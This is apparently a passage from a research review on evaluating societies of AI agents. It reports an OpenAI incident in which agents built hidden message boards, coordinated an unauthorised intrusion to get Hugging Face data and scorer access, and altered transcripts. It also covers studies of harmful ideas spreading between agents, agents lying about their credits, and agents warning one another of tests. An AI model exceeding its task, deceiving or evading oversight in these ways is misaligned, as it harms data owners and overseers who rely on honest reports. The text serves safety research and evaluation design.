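All three routes to collective harm appear in the record. On 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face, and another confirmed and shared it. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents specialised in different parts of the intrusion, while a few coordinated the rest. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. That is plausible, but there was no isolated group of the same size to compare it with. The same was true of the Navier–Stokes proof, the beneficial counterpart to this case.

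The evidence for conformity is weaker. One agent recognised that the intrusion was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated, then went ahead when a fellow agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. But an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while only 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective. Most seem to have joined because they thought it would help with their tasks. The agents on the board had already chosen to use an unauthorised channel, so 90% is probably much higher than the share of all agents that would have joined.

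A few agents refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left, and describes others that tried to stop the transfer of private data. Peer pressure sometimes restrained agents too. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a real person for access, another rejected the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. But Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting people, and that no agent did so.

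#### What made it possible?

OpenAI blames an unusual combination of conditions, some better documented than others.

| Condition | Evidence | How certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among these | Strong association, though an unsolved task may still be possible |
| A shared aim | The agents wrote that they wanted to pass the same scorer | Observed |
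| A common channel | The message board's records survive | Observed |
| Persistence | Agents with more reasoning effort joined the board more often | Measured, but longer runs also gave agents more time to find the board |
| Training to collaborate | OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams and later found unauthorised communication during training | Inferred |

The last row matters most for other developers, because many of them want agents that work well in teams. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company normally gives agents a special tool for talking to each other, and it believes the agents generalised from using it to making their own channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. This is consistent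 with OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it. A stronger test would be to train two otherwise similar models, one with teamwork and one without, and compare how often they create such channels.

OpenAI calls the combination "rare and unexpected". That is hard to accept fully, because agents had already built a message board during training in May. OpenAI's repairs erased the board in early July, but agents made a new one within days. Agents from its tests had also left notes for one another on a public wiki, so closing a channel did not remove the tendency to look for one. Instructions may help more, since OpenAI found in preliminary experiments after the incident that the system prompt and software it uses for customers could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task.

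#### How much could the investigators see?

The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove confidential information. The investigators could not question the main model themselves, and they did not cover the message boards that agents used during training or what agents did after 13 July. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests, but they could have missed a subtler one.

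The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the intrusion. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One researcher jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Wijk and colleagues also accepted about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, and they admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. The main events are well supported, since messages and transcripts can be checked against each other. The figures on motives, such as the 97 in 100, deserve less trust because nobody had time to check them carefully.

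### How easily do risky instructions spread?

The agents in the incident had the same kind of task and mostly ran on one model. An agent that posts a risky instruction on an open forum has a more varied audience. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 posts for words that call for action, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and found them in 18.4%. Replies to these posts warned of danger more often than replies to other posts did.

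This is weak evidence of how many instructions were dangerous, since even a pancake recipe would count because it tells the reader how to do something. The method also identified warnings by words such as "unsafe" and "risky", which agents may use in any discussion of computer security. Most importantly, nobody knows whether any agent carried out the instructions, so the study is better evidence that some agents object to risky advice than that their objections protect anyone.

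In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tracked how ideas spread between agents. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea to promote, using a prompt they had refined over many rounds to make it more contagious. Some ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. They counted an agent as infected only if, at the end of the experiment, its memory file clearly argued for the idea.

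Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. The belief in AI dominance spread to agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but to none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach the others only through one go-between, the idea usually did not get past it. Agents without a task or an identity of their own were more susceptible, and a short warning in the prompt made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

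This seems to conflict with an intrusion that hundreds of agents joined within a day. The likely explanation is that the coding agents would have had to abandon their work to follow the new idea, while the agents at OpenAI thought the intrusion would help them finish theirs. If so, agents may be much better at resisting a strange ideology than a forbidden shortcut. Researchers could test this by giving the coding team an impossible task and having one member suggest a way to cheat. They could then see whether the short warning still works when the bad idea looks useful.

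## How should a society of agents be evaluated?

Developers usually test agents one at a time, but a group can fail even if every member passes. Suppose a company has one agent that reads invoices and another that pays them. The first passes its test because it has no access to the bank account and so can't pay a forged invoice. The second pays whatever its colleagues request, and it passes because all the colleagues in its test are reliable. Once the company connects the two, the first agent mistakes a forged invoice for a real one and sends the second a payment request. The second treats the request as already approved and pays it.

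*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that safe agents do not guarantee a safe collection of agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes many failures that appear only when agents interact, including failures like the one with the invoice, which security engineers call a "confused deputy".

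A test of a single agent covers only the messages its tester thought of. In a society, most of the messages an agent reads come from other agents, and they change as the agents react to one another. Single-agent tests can also make an agent look worse than it would be in a group. For example, when agents ranked equipment for survival on the Moon, the group weakened the effect of a saboteur's advice. Testing agents individually still takes little effort and can find those that are dangerous on their own, but it can't replace testing the group.

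### What a group test has to specify

A test of a society of agents should cover the files, feeds and tools that the agents share, because one agent can influence another through a shared document without sending a message. Researchers also have to count societies rather than agents as their sample size, because fifty agents that talk to each other for a week provide only one example of how such a society develops.

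The right baseline depends on the claim. The equal-compute baseline tests whether communication helped, and a comparison with human groups given the same task and instructions tests whether agents behave like people. The best-member baseline, which tests for collective intelligence, is easy to set too high when the group is large. Suppose 50 equally good agents each answer 100 questions and are right 60% of the time. The highest of their 50 scores will be about 71% by luck alone. A group that scored 68% would seem to fall short of its best member, even though every member's true accuracy is 60%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best member on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

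The test also has to last long enough. Reid and colleagues point out that failures of interaction often take time to emerge and spread, so a single round of questions and answers will usually miss them. A society of copies of one model may also behave quite differently from a mixed one, so if two societies differ in both their models and their rules, nobody can tell which caused a difference in their behavior.

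Finally, researchers should record what happens to the owners, since agents can reach agreement by giving up their owners' views.

### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observing a live platform | A pattern exists outside the laboratory | Whether agents, owners or the site caused it |
| Posting tests with probing agents | How the society responds to those posts | Why it responds that way |
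| Simulating a society with known rules | What those rules can produce | Whether the same happens elsewhere |
| Changing one thing in some of the groups | Whether that thing matters | Whether it matters under other conditions |
| Investigating an incident | How a real failure unfolded | How often such failures happen |

Observation and probing are the most realistic methods but the weakest at identifying causes. For instance, the Superminds Test could not establish whether the agents that ignored its questions lacked the ability or the motive to answer.

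Interventions are best for finding causes. Researchers can cut communication to measure the total effect of contact between agents, but this effect includes the gain from simply reconsidering an answer. To separate out that gain, they can shuffle the replies so that each agent receives comments of the usual length and style from another thread. If accuracy rises as much as with real replies, the benefit comes from the second attempt and not from what the other agents knew. To test how stable a convention is, researchers can add a minority of agents that never change their choice, as in the naming game.

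Investigating an incident can uncover a mechanism that nobody would have thought to test. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies have their own computers and share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

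The case shows that a false belief can spread through a file, and that mixing models from different companies does not necessarily stop it. How common such episodes are can't be judged from one case. Nobody reran the four days without the file, so o3's insistence may have mattered as much as the file did.

### Measuring whether a group is more than its parts

A test score shows how well a group did, but not whether its members together contributed something that none of them had separately. Some researchers measure this joint contribution with information theory, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and anything that helps us predict the result provides information about it.

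In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) divide what several agents know about an outcome into three kinds of information. Information is redundant if more than one agent has it, unique if only one has it, and synergistic if it appears only when we combine what the agents know. They would call a group's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

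Take two agents that each know whether their own owner is free on Tuesday. Each owner is free with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and the outcome is whether the two can meet. They can meet with probability 1/4, so the uncertainty about the outcome is

$$H = -\tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{3}{4} \approx 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

The two calendars together remove all of this uncertainty. If only one calendar is known and its owner is busy, there will be no meeting, so no uncertainty remains. If its owner is free, the chance of a meeting is 50%, which leaves one bit. On average half a bit remains, so each calendar alone provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

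We now want to split the total:

$$0.811 = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}$$

The calculations so far don't determine all four parts, so researchers have to choose a definition for one of them. A common rule sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions, which is 0.311 here. Nothing is then left for the unique parts, and the synergy is 0.5 bits. (The rule calls some of the information redundant although the calendars are independent, a quirk that Riedl and Rosas mention.)

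They also work through a mathematically identical example under a different rule, which counts as synergy only what somebody could reveal about the outcome without giving away either calendar. For example, a go-between could announce only whether the two calendars match. A meeting is impossible if they differ and has a 50% chance if they match, so the announcement provides 0.311 bits of information about the outcome. The synergy is therefore 0.5 or 0.311 bits depending on the definition, and a reported figure means little unless the definition is stated. Riedl and Rosas recommend naming the rule and checking the result with a second one.

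The calendars have this synergy even if the agents never communicate. The synergy shows that the agents could gain by pooling what they know, but not that they actually pool it. Researchers have to follow agents over time to find out whether they coordinate.

#### Ten agents guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, did this with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers should add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 20 too low and every agent adds 5, the next total is 30 too high. Agents that all react alike can keep overshooting like this, so they need to react differently from one another.

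One of the measures compares the group with its members:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and $I$ is the information that one quantity provides about another. $S$ is positive if the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what the agents' guesses provide separately. A negative value is inconclusive, because $S$ can subtract the same information up to ten times, once for each agent that provides it. A second measure is the median synergy across the 45 pairs of agents.

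Riedl compared the results with data shuffled in two ways. Swapping guesses between agents destroys stable roles, such as one agent always guessing low. Shifting each agent's guesses in time preserves its habits but breaks its coordination with the others. A pattern that disappears only when guesses are swapped between agents depends on the agents' roles.

There were 200 groups for each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the rules, the second gave each agent a persona, and the third also told agents to think about what the others might do. Both measures were above zero on average with all three prompts. However, only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant on the first measure at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, so the evidence for emergence comes from combining the groups. The clearest difference between the prompts was that the agents'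 guesses reliably predicted the group's next error only with the third.

Success rates were similar with all three prompts, so better coordination did not make the groups measurably more successful. However, Riedl found that groups did better when synergy and redundancy were both high, though neither predicted success on its own. This suggests that agents need a common aim as well as different roles, but the evidence comes from a single game.

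These measures therefore don't show collective intelligence in the sense of a group beating its best member. Riedl says the study does not try to show that a team beats one agent. In preliminary tests, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. One agent that controlled the whole total could simply have halved the remaining range each round.

Applying the method to a large society is also hard. The number of parts grows so fast with the number of agents that Riedl and Rosas consider a full decomposition unmanageable for six or more. Researchers can look at groups of two or three agents instead, but they may miss a pattern that involves ten at once. They also can't tell what caused synergy just by observing it, so they still need to change something at random, as Riedl did with the prompts.

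### Five cities in Emergence World

The guessing game leaves out almost everything that makes a society complicated. At the other extreme, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) puts ten agents at a time into a simulated city for 15 days. The city has more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library, a police station, shops and homes. Its time and weather match New York's, and agents can read real news and search the internet.

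The ten agents have different roles, including scientist, explorer, conflict mediator, resource strategist and community anchor. Each has a record of past events, a diary and notes on its relationships. The agents can use more than 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places. For instance, they can vote only at the town hall. A proposal can change the rules, create a new agent or remove one, and it needs 70% approval to pass. Agents can also write new tools, which are added if approved by a vote.

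An agent's energy falls constantly, and it dies at zero. Each agent starts with three credits, which it can spend to recharge. Agents can earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents' tools include commands for stealing, punching and burning down buildings.

Four cities each ran on one model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Everything else was the same.

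| City | Agents alive after 15 days | Thefts, punches and arson | Verified deceptions | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | none | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | rose almost steadily throughout | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | rose fast until all had died | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 | 15 |

All the Grok agents died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes and died with little violence, presumably because they ran out of energy. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, which Akkil and colleagues compare to rubber-stamping. In the mixed city, two Claude agents wrote research papers that cited each other, and one of them built a monument to dead agents.

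The Claude city had no crimes but the most verified deceptions. Typically, an agent told others that it was out of credits and would shut down, when the ledger showed that it still had some. This is a total rather than a rate, so it is high partly because ten Claude agents were alive for all 15 days, while the Grok agents lasted at most four.

The deception figures also show why researchers should check the verdicts of language-model judges. In the mixed city, the judge flagged 28 cases as deception, but the logs and the ledger confirmed only 12. Seven were false alarms, some of them truthful reports of theft, and nobody could check the other nine.

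#### What can five cities support?

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each set-up "several times", without giving a number, and they report one representative run of each. The ten agents in a run share a city and affect one another, so the published evidence on each model is a single observation.

Suppose everyone survived in three Claude cities and everyone died in three Grok cities. If the model made no difference, the chance that three survivals and three collapses would be divided this way is one in 20. With only one city per model, the chance would be one in two. Still, the contrast between total survival and total collapse is large, and Akkil and colleagues say that the general outcome was the same in every run, so the choice of model plausibly has a strong effect under these particular rules. But they do not claim to rank the models, and they used mostly cheaper versions that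 are now out of date.

Akkil and colleagues' argument that safety depends on the surrounding population has less support. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own city but in only 0.4% in the mixed one, which the researchers attribute to better-behaved neighbours. However, the first figure comes from a city that collapsed within days, and Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed city. An agent's role may also matter a lot, since the three Gemini agents in the mixed city broke rules in 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of their actions. The change among Claude agents, from no violations to three in 8,168 actions, is too small to interpret. Running the mixed city several times with the models rotated through the roles would help separate these influences.

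The agents' instructions also encouraged some of the violence. The conflict mediator's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. Every agent's prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to regain influence, although it added that physical violence was a crime. These instructions were the same in all five cities, so they don't explain why the results differed. But other instructions might have changed how the cities ranked.

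Akkil and colleagues also suggest that the first week could predict how a society will end up, because the cities had already diverged by then. Such a pattern is easy to see once the outcomes are known, so a proper test would fix a prediction rule now and apply it to the first week of new cities.

### Starting from a single interaction

It is hard to tell what caused the arson in a city with 120 tools, live news and ten personalities. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci and colleagues argue for starting instead with a single interaction, when one agent reads what another has produced. They think that lists of possible failures don't identify the causes of those failures, and that a complex society has too many causes acting at once to separate by observation. Developers can also change the details of an interaction, such as who sees what, in which order and with how much memory. If one of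 these details causes the harm, changing it may prevent the harm without retraining any model.

The method has five stages. Researchers choose a risk, write the local rules that might produce it, and run agents under those rules to see whether the risk appears. They then test changes that might prevent it, and finally compare the results with data from real platforms. The approach comes from the social sciences, where Thomas Schelling used a simple model to show that strongly segregated neighbourhoods can arise even if each resident has only a mild preference for similar neighbours.

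Pierucci and colleagues applied the method to herding, in which agents all choose the same items because others did. Their agents browsed a feed modelled on Moltbook and decided which of its 48 news items to endorse. The items appeared in a new random order each time. Depending on the version, the agents saw no likes, the likes that had built up, or like counts the researchers had set.

An item's position in the list affected agents' choices far more than its number of likes. Agents almost always chose from the first few items and ignored those far down the list, however many likes they had. Near the top, having some likes helped an item, but having more made no consistent difference. Manipulating the ranking would therefore steer these agents more effectively than buying likes. A developer could counter this by showing each agent the items in a different order.

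A larger simulation would have had trouble separating these two influences, because popular items usually rise to the top. The experiment shows that position can produce herding, but it doesn't show that this happens on Moltbook, where agents have memories and owners. The fifth stage matters because a simple rule can reproduce a real pattern for the wrong reason. For herding, Pierucci and colleagues describe only the simulation. They could complete the argument by persuading a real platform to randomise the feed order for some of its agents.

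### Testing the whole system

A company that wants to deploy agents next month can't wait for researchers to isolate every mechanism. Reid and colleagues recommend testing all the agents together in the configuration the company plans to use, letting them interact over many rounds in a closed environment. Testers start with few agents and few permitted actions, and add more as their confidence grows.

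The testers also cause faults on purpose. They might switch off one agent, delay a message, corrupt an intermediate result or make two tools give contradictory answers. They could insert a forged invoice to see whether any agent stops it before payment, and whether the company can undo the damage. They can also test the human supervisors by slipping known errors into the requests for approval and counting how many the supervisors catch.

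How much of this is possible depends on who controls the agents. A company that controls all of them can test the whole system. If several companies' agents trade under common rules, no company can inspect the others' agents, so Reid and colleagues suggest that the rules should require joint tests. On an open platform, a company can only guess which agents its own will meet. It can build plausible partners and opponents, but the test is only as good as the guess. The population also changes, so an agent that books restaurant tables may pass a test with five competitors and face fifty six months later.

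Reid and colleagues describe a wide gap between what even thorough tests cover and what happens after deployment, partly because the number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of agents. The same starting point can also lead to different results, so testers have to repeat each run.

### A design with 1,000 owners

Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people, each with a paired agent, and assign them at random to 20 societies of 50. Agents can write to one another in ten of the societies, chosen at random, but not in the other ten. For four weeks, all the agents run similar errands for their owners, such as finding a plumber, and also work on problems with checkable answers. Every society has the same mix of models, and every agent has the same computing budget, which also covers its messages.

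The researchers should calculate one average for each society and compare ten averages with ten others, which gives them 20 observations. Comparing 500 owners with 500 others would overstate the evidence, because results within a society aren't independent. If one agent finds a supplier that saves €30 and tells the rest of its society, 50 owners save €30 because of one lucky find.

The difference can decide the result. Say that savings vary between owners in the same society with a standard deviation of €30, and that the societies' underlying averages vary with a standard deviation of €9, in both halves of the experiment. If $m$ is the number of owners per society and $k$ the number of societies in each half, the standard error of the difference between the halves is

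$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\left(9^2 + \frac{30^2}{m}\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{10}\left(81 + \frac{900}{50}\right)} \approx €4.40$$

Treating the 1,000 owners as independent would give a standard error of only about €2. If owners in the communicating societies saved €5 more on average, this mistake would put the probability of chance alone producing such a gap at about 1%, when the correct figure is about 28%. Adding owners to each society helps only a little, because it shrinks the 900/50 but doesn't change the 81. Splitting the same 1,000 owners into 40 societies of 25 would lower the standard error to about €3.40, but smaller societies may behave differently.

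The researchers would need at least four measures.

| Measure | What to record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of the checkable problems that the society solves | Isolated agents with the same total budget, and the best member, chosen on other problems |
| Harm | Whether a forbidden action spreads beyond the first agent, and the damage it does | Isolated agents that face the same temptation |
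| Novelty | Rules or methods that pass the test from the printer queue | The agents' prompts and known human practices |
| Owner benefit | Money and time saved, minus the cost of the agent, and private facts revealed | Owners of isolated agents |

The average benefit to owners isn't enough to judge a society by. If 40 owners each gain €10 and ten each lose €20, the society gains €200, but a fifth of the owners would have been better off outside it. Researchers should measure the benefit from receipts as well as asking owners, because people in Anthropic's market hardly noticed when they were represented by a weaker agent. They should also choose one main measure in advance, because with four independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

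Ten societies of communicating agents are too few to rule out rare harms. Even if no harm occurred in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To find a harm that occurs in one society in a hundred, researchers would need to run hundreds of societies, or make the harmful behavior more tempting to the agents and accept a less realistic test.

If the communicating societies did better, a second experiment could shuffle the replies to test whether their content mattered. Adding shuffled replies to the first experiment as a third condition would leave only six or seven societies per condition.

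### Cost, consent and agents that recognise a test

At a hypothetical €2 per agent per day, running 1,000 agents for four weeks would cost €56,000, plus any payment to their owners. Researchers could first run many cheap societies with simulated owners and use real owners only for the most important comparison. Simulated runs don't risk anyone's money or privacy, but real owners are needed to report when their agents misunderstand them.

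Real owners would have to agree to more than they would in an ordinary survey, because their agents may share details of their budget or health with 49 strangers' agents. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which agents that summarised meetings between several parties leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases, despite explicit instructions not to. An owner can leave the experiment, but the other agents will still have the information unless the researchers delete it. The plumbers and sellers whom the agents contact haven't agreed to anything, so the researchers should limit what agents can promise or ask of outsiders. On an open forum, test posts also use up other owners' tokens.

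Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Reid and colleagues point out that a single example shows that an agent can do something, but no number of tests can prove that it can't or won't. This problem is worse in a society, because one agent that suspects a test can warn the others.

In the design with 1,000 owners, suspicion of being tested could distort the main comparison. Agents that can communicate might warn one another that they are being watched and behave well as a result, while isolated agents would each have to work it out alone. The communicating societies would then look safer than they are. Giving the agents real errands for real owners would make the test less obvious, as long as the owners don't mention the experiment to them. The researchers could also search the messages for signs of suspicion and see how far it spread in each society. But an agent can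 suspect a test without writing it down, so even after a good result, the researchers should monitor the agents in ordinary use.
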